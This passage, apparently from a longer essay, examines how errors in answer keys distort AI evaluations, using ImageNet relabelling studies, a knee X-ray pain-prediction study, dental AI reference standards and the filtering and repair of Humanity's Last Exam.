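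The study then scored 34 pretrained networks on the 1,428 mis-keyed images, once against the old labels (the repeat rate) and once against the corrected ones (the correction rate). Four of the networks give an idea of the range. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50, NASNet-large is a much larger network, and AlexNet is the 2012 network that began the field's rapid progress.

| Network | Repeat rate | Correction rate | Some third answer |
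|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 12.7% |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 14.1% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 30.0% |

NASNet-large repeated the key's errors three times as often as ResNet-18. On these images, it ranked first of the 34 models by the old labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first.

Every network still corrected far more errors than it repeated, so by the identity in the previous section the errors lowered all the scores. With the ambiguous images removed, mis-keyed images make up 2.9% of the test and lower ResNet-18's score by 2.2 points and NASNet-large's by 1.4. NASNet-large gains about 0.9 points on ResNet-18 because it learned more of the mistakes.

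Size doesn't fully explain these results. AlexNet, a weak classifier, often gives a third answer, so it neither repeats nor corrects many label errors. The ResNet-50 in the table, from the PyTorch software library, came second on the corrected labels, while a version from another library, Keras, came 28th. The screen also favours some networks. The mis-keyed images are ones on which a ResNet-50 preferred another class and the workers agreed with it, so networks that resemble it should do well on them. Errors that this ResNet-50 had learned would seldom have reached the workers, so the repeat rates in the table are probably too low.

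### One process for training and test labels

The classifiers never saw the test labels, but they could repeat the errors in them because ImageNet's creators had labelled the training images in the same way. A classifier learns whatever helps it predict a label, including patterns introduced by the search engines and the workers. If enough feather boas in the training set are labelled "quill", a network with sufficient capacity will learn which feather boas tend to get that label and repeat the mistake on the test set. It could not do this with purely random errors, because memorising a random wrong label in training does not help it predict the errors in new images' labels.

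Classifiers' answers on pictures of several objects show how much of the labelling process they have learned. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes, and nothing in the picture makes "desktop computer" the one right answer. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier picking one of the correct labels at random would match the old label on about 30% of such images. The classifier Noisy Student matched it on 71%. Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern with pickelhauben, spiked German army helmets. People tend to name the military uniform as the main object in these pictures, but classifiers answer "pickelhaube". They have probably learned that pictures found under "pickelhaube" often contain a uniform, while those found under "military uniform" seldom contain the helmet.

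*Pervasive Label Errors* offers two explanations for the larger networks' higher repeat rates. Larger networks may have more capacity to learn the errors in the training labels. Or designers may have spent years keeping whichever designs scored best on the old test labels, and so selected for networks that repeat those labels' errors. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

An experiment by Beyer and colleagues supports the first explanation, because it kept the network's design fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of the usual 90. Its score on the old labels hardly changed (76.0% to 75.9%), but its score on the new labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. They then removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels didn't match a stronger classifier's predictions, and repeated the long training. The network reached 83.3% on the new labels, which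 suggests that long training had done harm mainly when the labels contained errors.

The same thing can happen with an AI overseer. If developers train a judge on experts' past verdicts and then score it against new verdicts from the same experts, the judge can learn the experts' habitual errors and get credit for repeating them, even if no test answers have leaked.

### Repeat rates above one half

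*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models that learned to recognise images from other sources. Trained annotators relabelled 31,250 of the validation images, covering 625 classes. The study left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify. On 9.5% of the images, the old label was wrong and another ImageNet class was present.

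The paper doesn't report repeat rates, but they can be calculated from its figures for the share of images on which each model matched the old labels, the new labels or both. The last column of the table shows the identity applied to these mis-keyed images.

| Model | How it classifies | Repeat rate | Correction rate | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 61% | 28% | +3.1 |
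| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 58% | 29% | +2.7 |
| DINOv3 (7 billion parameters) | Finds the most similar labelled ImageNet images | 54% | 28% | +2.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Matches images to class names | 48% | 34% | +1.2 |
| DINOv3 (smaller version) | Matches images to class names | 44% | 36% | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Chat model that accepts images | 38% | 38% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Chat model that accepts images | 30% | 39% | −0.9 |

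Repeating a label error raises a model's score in this table. EVA-02, the best model on the old labels, repeats about twice as many errors as it corrects, and its score gains three points from them. Of the two DINOv3 models, the one that uses ImageNet's training labels repeats more errors, but the models also differ in size, which may account for some of the difference. Models that don't rely on those labels still repeat 30% to 48% of the errors, presumably because pictures that misled the workers can mislead models too.

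EVA-02 led GPT-4o by 13.7 points on the old labels and by 7.7 on the new ones. Images whose old label was wrong account for about half of that 6-point drop. The rest comes from images with several correct labels, where the new scoring is easier to satisfy, and from images with no correct label, where Kisel and colleagues count every model's answer as correct.

The new labels are not final either. The annotators rechecked the images where the old and new labels conflicted, and saw GPT-4o's answer among several suggestions with no source given. In about half the cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the new label, they adopted its answer or added it to their own. With the revised labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%, so its correction rate in the table is probably too low, unless the suggestions swayed the annotators.

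The same group has since relabelled all 50,000 images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that about 12% of the old labels are wrong, a third of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none. Some corrections took research. For example, the annotators changed one snake's label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

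### When rankings survive relabelling

Still, correcting the labels often leaves the order of the models almost unchanged. *Pervasive Label Errors* found this for its 34 networks on the full test set, where the confirmed errors are too rare to outweigh most of the gaps between networks. NASNet-large beats ResNet-50 by 6.5 points on the original labels, and the confirmed errors account for about 0.4 of those points. By the study's calculation, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabeled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

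Rankings can hold even when the key is much worse than that. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images an earlier model had failed to classify. Of its images that come from ImageNet, 32% have no correct answer in the key. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the images that contain an ImageNet class, accepting only classes that relabelling had found in them. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. This is a single-author preprint, and AI coding agents ran the experiments under Guo's direction.

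The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% because two large changes nearly cancelled out. It gained points on 26% of the images it had previously got wrong, and lost them on 13% of those it had got right, where its answer had matched the old key but named something that wasn't in the picture. Adding the new answers while keeping the old ones raised the same model's score by eight points. This more lenient scoring stops penalising an overseer who corrects the key, but still rewards one who repeats its errors.

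Rankings should be stable when the models differ widely in accuracy or learned from the same labels. An oversight experiment may meet neither condition.

The new labels changed the rankings of only some of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues compared. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stayed in the top two places, well ahead of the rest, and three chat models stayed in the bottom three. These places held even though GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points and EVA-02 only 0.05. The five models in between, which had been within about two points of each other, all changed places. EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, led a version of SigLIP 2 by 1.25 points on the old labels and trailed it by 0.2 on the new ones.

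## X-rays: when the key is another expert's reading of the same image

Relabelling ImageNet replaced one set of human readings with a more careful one. A careful look can usually settle whether a photograph shows a school bus, but it doesn't help when every expert who looks at an image overlooks the same thing. Radiologists learn to look for particular signs on an X-ray. Where their readings are the answer key, a model that picks up other signs of disease will lose points whenever it disagrees with them, and it will look worse than it is until someone scores it against evidence that radiologists did not produce.

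### Predicting pain instead of the grade

Knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, affects about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Doctors usually judge its severity from an X-ray using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no sign of disease) to 4 (severe). A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. The main signs are bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The grade's creators developed it in the 1950s on white British patients.

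Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays received the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress or social isolation, as researchers had concluded, or from damage in Black patients' knees that the grade fails to record.

In 2021 a team of computer scientists, economists and public-health researchers tested this possibility by training a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Patients had answered questions about pain during activities such as fully straightening the knee, and their answers produced a score from 0 (worst)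 to 100. The researchers trained the network, a ResNet-18, on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

As a secondary task, the network learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 of their other findings. The researchers added this task to steer the network towards medically relevant features, but they chose the final version by how well it predicted pain.

They then asked how much of the pain gap between groups remained among patients with equally severe disease, measuring severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

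| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the network's prediction | Share accounted for by the grade | Share accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and all others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

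For the racial gap, the 95% confidence intervals were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The intervals for income and education were wider relative to the differences.

### The same network with the grade as its key

The network would have scored badly if the researchers had used the radiologists' grade as the answer key. When they sorted its predictions into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bin matched the grade only 49% of the time. Random sorting would have matched about 28% of the time, based on the grades at the first visit in the same dataset.

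A network that learns to copy the grade does much better. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage*, trained one on Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays. It gave the exact grade for 68% of knees and was within one grade for 94%. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* (2025), a review of recent work, describes copying the grade as a goal that is still common. Developers hope that such networks will make readings faster and more consistent, but the networks also miss whatever the grade leaves out.

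When the key is patients' pain, the pain-trained network does better than the grade, explaining 16% of the variation in pain scores compared with 10% for the grade.

The choice of key also affects who might get surgery. Formal guidelines for knee replacement require only some evidence of damage on the X-ray, but patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. The researchers simulated a rule that selects knees with severe pain and a grade of 3 or 4, then replaced the grade with the network's severity bins, which classed the same number of knees as severe. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, so at least half of the network's selections in this group would count as false alarms if the grade were the key.

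Under the earlier identity, any of those knees that really had severe damage would add to the network's correction rate and lower its score. But the network's disagreements with the grade can't all be corrections, because a measure that explains 16% of the variation in pain also makes many mistakes.

### Pain or damage?

The same joint damage can hurt one person more than another, depending on stress, mood, past experience and many other factors. If the network departs from the grade because it has picked up something about the patient rather than the joint, the grade may be accurate about the damage and the network accurate about the pain. In that case, the network has not corrected an error in the grade.

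Race is the most obvious candidate. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that AI models can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. A network that recognised race could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong in the joint. Adjusting for its predictions would then shrink the racial gap in pain simply because the predictions stood in for race.

The network learned something besides group membership. Its predictions still tracked pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and within each racial, income and education group, the predictions tracked pain better than the grade did. These checks don't show how much of the 43% comes from the joint.

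The researchers also retrained the network after removing all Black patients from the training data, which left it almost no way to learn that Black patients report more pain. Its predictions still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, the multiple averaged 4.9. The researchers attribute the improvement to a more diverse set of knees, but the network would also improve if it had partly learned to recognise race.

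The results from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays don't, are harder to interpret. In the approximately 22% of observations that had MRI readings, the readings accounted for 2% of the racial gap and the network for 52%. The researchers present this as evidence that the network outperforms more than one expert measure. But it also fits poorly with their explanation, because much of the damage that the grade misses should appear on MRI. They had condensed the readings into ten yes-or-no variables, however, which may have discarded the relevant detail. They also couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used.

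Comparing a person's two knees is one way to separate the two explanations, because race, income and pain tolerance are the same for both knees and can't explain why only one hurts. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applied this design to the grade itself, using 3,021 people from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States whose knees differed in pain. Among the American participants, who came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a grade of 2 raised the odds of frequent pain 3.5-fold in Black people and 3.7-fold in white people, compared with a grade of 0. So the grade records painful damage in both groups. It also misses some, since 44% of the knees with a grade of 0 hurt, although that figure is inflated because the researchers selected people with one painful knee.

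The 2021 team adjusted for patients' characteristics but did not compare each patient's two knees. If a person's knees had the same grade and the network usually predicted a worse score for the one that hurt, the signal would have to come from the knee.

MRI can measure damage without relying on pain or the X-ray. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues examined 2,561 knees with an X-ray grade of 0 (healthy) or 1 (doubtful) and found cartilage damage on MRI in 31% of them. A network given only the X-ray could partly tell which knees were damaged. Given one damaged and one undamaged knee, it rated the damaged one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among knees with a grade of 0, the figure was 70%. The X-ray therefore contains signs of damage that the grade doesn't reflect, so a model can be right to disagree with the grade. But this was a different network from the pain-trained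 one, so the result doesn't show that the pain-trained network relied on those signs.

Patients whom the pain-trained network rated as more severe were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even after adjusting for their initial pain, and their grades worsened slightly more. The most useful evidence would show whether knee replacement relieves pain in patients whom the network rates as severe but the grade does not. The researchers had no such data and call their analysis of surgery speculative.

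An earlier study, *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), found no advantage for automated measurements. It used 2,756 participants from a different dataset, the Multicentre Osteoarthritis Study, and compared software that measured bone shape and texture from front and side views with 36 separate expert readings of the same images. For patients who gave consistent answers about pain on three occasions, the software scored 73.1% at distinguishing painful from painless knees and the expert readings scored 73.9%, on the same scale as above. Detailed expert readings may capture much of what a single grade leaves out. But the software relied on predefined kinds of measurement, and in the 2021 study, adjusting for 19 of the radiologists' findings did not weaken the link between the network's predictions and pain.

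### Three questions about any reference

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews dental AI that looks for apical periodontitis, an infection at the root of a tooth. It separates three properties of a reference standard that are easy to confuse: whether the people who made it worked without the data under test, how accurate it is, and whether it measures what it is claimed to measure.

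Of the 44 studies in the review, 33 scored the AI against an expert's reading of the same image the AI received, and one didn't give enough information to tell. Only eight used an independent reference, and two of those used treatment outcomes recorded years later, which test prognosis rather than detection. The review was not meant to cover the whole literature, so the counts describe only these 44 studies, and no second person repeated the coding.

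A reader and a model that use the same image will both miss a lesion that the image doesn't show. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the infections that tissue samples confirmed. Hiding the model's output keeps the reader from copying it, but both still depend on the same image.

The review works out what this could mean for a published result. Suppose a model flags 90% of the lesions that readers mark and 2% of the teeth they consider healthy, and the readers themselves find 27% of real infections. If the model behaves just as the readers' labels would predict, it detects

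0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

or 26% of infections, although its reported figure is 90%. A real model could do worse than this if it shares the readers' blind spots, or better if it finds lesions that they miss. The readers' labels can't show which, because they count every such find as a false alarm. Some finds are possible in principle. In one of the studies, measurements of image texture helped to distinguish healthy bone from lesions that only a three-dimensional scan had revealed. Training a model to copy the readers teaches it to ignore that information.

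An independent key doesn't always favour the AI. One commercial dental platform detected 92.3% of lesions when two readers of the same X-rays supplied the key. In another study, specialists supplied the key from three-dimensional scans, without seeing the X-rays. A platform from the same family detected 47.9% of lesions, while clinicians detected 65.3%. The first evaluation covered only 60 teeth and the two used different patients, so the change of key doesn't account for the whole difference.

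An independent reference can still be inaccurate. Three-dimensional scans, for example, miss some infections, especially in teeth with root fillings. A reference can also measure the wrong thing. A dark area at the root of a tooth usually means infection, but 5.6% of 1,611 such lesions in one series had another cause, as did 42% of 236 in a series of surgical biopsies. An expert's reading of the same X-ray is still a valid key for the narrower claim that a model marks what an expert would mark.

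The possible keys for knee osteoarthritis each have a different weakness.

| Key | Independent of the X-ray? | Accuracy | Does it measure joint damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grade | No | 31% of knees with a grade of 0 or 1 have cartilage damage on MRI | Partly, through changes in bone and the width of the joint |
| Patient's reported pain | Yes | Varies between occasions | Indirectly, since pain also has other causes |
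| Expert reading of an MRI scan | Yes, it uses a different image | Imperfect compared with looking inside the joint | Yes, including soft tissue |

### The price of an independent key

Independent keys are scarce. According to slides on the knee study from the National Academies, every hospital's system has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find. MRI is also expensive, and in the work by Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 46% of the knees graded 0 or 1 lacked complete MRI labels. The knees with and without complete labels were similar in age and grade but may have differed in other ways.

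Pain scores are also noisy. Neither the grade nor the network explains much of the variation in pain, so pain scores can show which does better over thousands of knees, but not which is right about a particular knee. Minciullo and colleagues reduced the noise by asking about pain three times, but that analysis included only 1,066 of their 2,756 participants.

Taking the answer key from a different source, such as MRI, doesn't remove expert judgment altogether. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues counted a knee as damaged if any region of its cartilage scored at least 2 on an MRI scale. A threshold of 1 would have raised the share of knees counted as damaged from 31% to 56%, and a threshold of 3 would have lowered it to under 1%. Experts choose the threshold, and their choice changes how often the X-ray grade appears to be wrong.

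Researchers can save money by obtaining the independent answer for only a sample of cases and correcting the overall result statistically. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* recommends either doing this or reporting the score as agreement with experts. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because ten hospitals that label their own X-rays by consensus produce a larger dataset with the same systematic errors.

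Oversight experiments could use independent outcomes for some of their questions, such as whether a repaired program stops crashing or a forecast comes true. An overseer who rejected the experts' reasoning and was right would then get credit. But such questions are limited in number, and some outcomes take years. The outcome must also match the question, since a patient may recover after a wrong diagnosis.

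## Humanity's Last Exam: how choosing hard questions collects wrong keys

Few questions have answers that can be checked against an independent outcome, so most exams for AI models rely on answers that experts write. Many builders now make their exams harder by discarding any question that current models answer correctly. But they judge correctness by the key, so a question with a wrong key looks hard even if every model gets it right.

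Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test built this way. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, proposed questions in over a hundred subjects for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), each with an answer and a detailed explanation. About a quarter of the questions in the final exam are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer such as a number.

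Before a contributor could submit a question, the system put it to several models, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and another copy of GPT-4o compared their answers with the contributor's. A question with an exact answer passed only if no model matched the key. A multiple-choice question could survive one match, since a model might have guessed. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a slightly different rule for multiple choice: the models must on average do worse than random guessing.)

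The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and selected reviewers chose the best questions. The scoring guides dealt mainly with difficulty and the expertise required. The instructions estimated three to five minutes per question, and reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

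The first public version contained 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The organisers then invited the public to report errors, hired students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. The final exam has 2,500 questions.

Contributors had good reasons to want their questions accepted. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. An honest mistake in the answer made acceptance more likely, because a question was screened out if the models' answers matched the contributor's.

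### What the filter lets through

Take 1,000 proposed questions, of which 5%, or 50, are mis-keyed. Assume that no model gives the key's wrong answer on any of these, so all 50 survive the filter. If the models solve 60% of the 950 sound questions, 380 sound questions survive too, and 50 of the 430 survivors, or 11.6%, are mis-keyed. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, only 95 survive, and the share is 50 in 145, or 34.5%. The general formula, with *p* for the share of proposals that are mis-keyed and *s* for the share of sound questions that the models solve, is

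mis-keyed share of survivors = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The contributors are equally careful in both cases, but better models remove more of the sound questions while the mis-keyed ones stay. At *s* = 99%, the mis-keyed share would be 84%. For exact-answer questions, *s* is the share of sound questions that at least one model solves, so adding models to the filter has the same effect as using better ones.

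Not every mis-keyed question survives the filter, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor. If at least one model matched the wrong key on 20 of the 50 mis-keyed questions, the filter would remove those 20. With 90% of the sound questions solved, 30 of the remaining 125 questions, or 24%, would be mis-keyed. These 30 would be the ones where no model gave the contributor's wrong answer.

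This is the reverse of ImageNet, where the best classifiers had learned many of the key's mistakes. The models in the filter failed to give the key's answer on every surviving exact-answer question, so their repeat rate on the mis-keyed ones is close to zero, though not exactly zero because a model can answer differently the next time. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which was in the filter, scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%.

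When the repeat rate is near zero, the identity derived earlier gives a score of approximately the true accuracy minus the key error rate times the correction rate. If 34.5% of an exam is mis-keyed, a model that always gives the true answer scores 65.5%. A model that gives the true answer on half of the mis-keyed questions scores about 17 points below its true accuracy.

The loss should be greatest for the models in the filter and for others that reason like them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a related effect with AFLite, a procedure that repeatedly removes examples a model finds easy. A model almost always fell in the ranking when it was itself the filter. Human annotators also agreed less on the examples left by stronger filters, although the study did not establish whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

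A human expert who shares a contributor's misconception gets credit for the wrong answer if the models didn't share that misconception. This favours people in experiments that compare them with AI overseers on such questions. A filter based on people's answers would instead remove errors that people share.

### The same filter on images

The exam's rejected proposals aren't public, so nobody can check the derivation on them. Guo ran the experiment on ImageNet's relabelled validation images instead, 11.1% of which had a wrong original label. Keeping only the images that one ResNet-50 gets wrong leaves a quarter of them, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong leaves 1,892, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Only 11% of the 1,892 are what a builder of hard tests wants, correctly labelled pictures of one object that no classifier recognises.

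Guo's figures also show that the effect persists when most of the errors are filtered out. Only about a fifth of the mislabelled images pass the strictest filter, because at least one classifier agrees with the wrong label on the rest. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images pass, so most of the remaining images are mislabelled.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, is closer to the 90% case above. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, but the best classifiers miss very few correctly labelled images. The strictest filters built from such classifiers let through 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

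Careful review after filtering for hard questions can remove the extra wrong keys. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from photographs that a classifier had got wrong. One annotator, who saw no model output, checked 200 of these images and found wrong labels on 10% of those clear enough to judge, about the same as in ImageNet itself. The annotator marked 60 of the 200 unclear, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. For AdVQA, a set of questions about images chosen because they fooled models, Guo expected more disputed answers than in an unfiltered set but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. AdVQA excludes questions that annotators judged invalid. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had a harder job, because checking a graduate-level answer takes much longer than looking at a photograph.

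### How many of the keys are wrong

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company combined human review with AI analysis and later released a smaller, vetted set of questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to how the exam selected its questions.

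Phan and colleagues arrive at lower figures, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. They had expert reviewers check 200 questions, removed or revised questions with defects like those they found, and then had another 200 checked. The question's author could reply to any objection. Counting every question to which even one reviewer objected would raise the 18% to 25%, close to the FutureHouse result. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

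That is a good argument against trusting a lone dissenter. But an author's reply can persuade reviewers of a wrong answer, and a mistake that the author and reviewers share counts as agreement in either method. Some disagreement among experts also comes from ambiguous questions, which aren't mis-keyed.

Even the 15.4% figure doesn't require careless contributors. Suppose that the 70,000 attempts were all different questions, and that reviewers removed sound and mis-keyed questions at the same rate. Then about 2,000 mis-keyed questions among the 13,000 that reached review would produce that figure, and they would be less than 3% of the questions proposed. The percentage would be higher if fewer questions were proposed, which is likely because an attempt may be a second try at a reworded question.

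### Repairing the exam

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them from the team that develops its Qwen models, released HLE-Verified, the result of auditing the answer keys for the whole exam.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question's statement, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they found its statement and answer sound, which left 668 of the 2,500 unchanged. Because this stage covered every question, it avoids the bias of checking only the questions that models get wrong.

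The second stage dealt with flawed but repairable questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. After expert repair, 1,143 questions entered the revised set. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain because settling them would need unusual assumptions, outside authorities or other specialists.

Some of the answers the auditors repaired were plainly wrong. One question described a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye, and the key located the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A question like this can pass the filter without being hard. Other repairs are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often proposals are accepted when both are the same model. The key's answer was less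 than always, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The auditors changed it to always, which is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who had watched it run might have agreed with the original key.

The paper's abstract reports average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points for eight models on the full exam, and of 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty statement or answer. Its results table lists seven models, all tested on text-only questions. The last column of the table below is calculated from the others. For five of the seven models, the gain on the full exam is 26% of the gain on the revised questions, so the revised questions must make up about 26% of the exam.

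| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, repaired | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, repaired | All other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
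| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | about 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | about 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

The individual figures call for some caution, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical original scores in both places, and some gains quoted in the paper's text differ from its table by as much as one point.

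The original scores on the revised questions, between 8% and 20%, are only a rough guide to the repeat rate, because some of those questions had a faulty statement but a correct answer. They suggest that these newer models, which weren't used to filter the questions, also seldom share the key's errors. The order of the models on the full exam hardly changes, but some gaps do. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 7.1 points to 4.9, because Gemini matched more of the original answers to the revised questions than GPT-5.2 did, and fewer of the repaired answers.

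### Why the repaired questions look easy

Every model scores higher on the repaired questions than on the rest of the exam, by 19 points in Grok's case. One possible explanation is that the filter kept only questions where the models' answers didn't match the key. A question with a wrong key could survive without being difficult, so it should be easier than the others once the key is corrected.

The audit's use of models may also explain the higher scores on repaired questions. The prompt for the AI system that drafted repairs included earlier model responses to the question, and another model chose among the drafts. Experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the experts adopted an answer that a model had given. If unsure experts leaned towards the models' answers, the repaired key would agree with models more often than the correct answers do, and that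 alone would raise scores. The models' scores are within ten points of one another on the repaired questions but span 24 points on the others. Easy questions would narrow the spread, and so would a key that follows the answers models have in common.

The rest of the exam also contains the 689 uncertain questions. Some of their keys are probably wrong, which would lower the scores in the last column.

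The researchers' employer competes with the other developers in the table and has an interest in higher scores for models generally. Its own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, doesn't seem to have benefited more than the others, since it gained 8.2 points, less than the average of the seven models.

### Confidence and wrong keys

Zhai and colleagues report a strong association between models' confidence and errors in question statements or answer keys, but they tested this directly only for statements. They asked each model how confident it was on questions with a faulty statement, before and after the repair, and average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points. The rise makes sense because a model can notice that a condition is missing. But it never sees the key, so correcting the key alone gives it no reason to become more or less confident.

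A wrong key makes a model that is confident and correct look overconfident. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, above 70% for all the models they tested, and took this as a sign that models make things up. On the revised questions in HLE-Verified, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. This 35-point fall is close to its 38-point gain in accuracy, and the other models show the same match. The better calibration therefore mostly reflects the gain in accuracy and adds little evidence that the new keys are right.

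Auditors could look for questions on which several models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the key. Guo found that this kind of signal works on images. Of the images whose given labels had the lowest average confidence from the classifiers, 58% were mislabeled, nearly the same share as with the strictest filter.

However, agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) ran 16 model configurations three times each on a problem about effective gravity, and 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. On another problem, 21 runs dropped the same factor from a formula. According to the study, a majority vote would have made the error the official answer. The study's own answers come from a textbook where possible.

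### Separating the key from the question

The gain of 30 to 40 points combines the effects of clarifying questions and correcting wrong keys. When experts add a missing condition to a question, models may score higher because the question is clearer, even if the key was already right. A repair corrects a wrong key only when experts change the answer and leave the question as it was.

Audits of this kind often count wrong answers and flawed questions together. Ansari and colleagues, for example, put wrong solutions, ambiguous statements and missing assumptions in a single category. HLE-Verified records which parts of each question changed, so the two kinds of error could be separated. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the answer was more often at fault than the statement in mathematics and in biology and medicine, where more than 92% of the statements were valid but about 37%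 and 38% of the answers, respectively, were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors mostly couldn't decide.

On questions where only the answer changed, researchers could score the models' original responses against both the old key and the new one. This would give each model's repeat and correction rates, as it did for ImageNet. Limiting the comparison to repairs that experts made without seeing any model's answer would also show how much of the gain comes from experts following the models.

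## FrontierMath: what an audit finds depends on who does the checking

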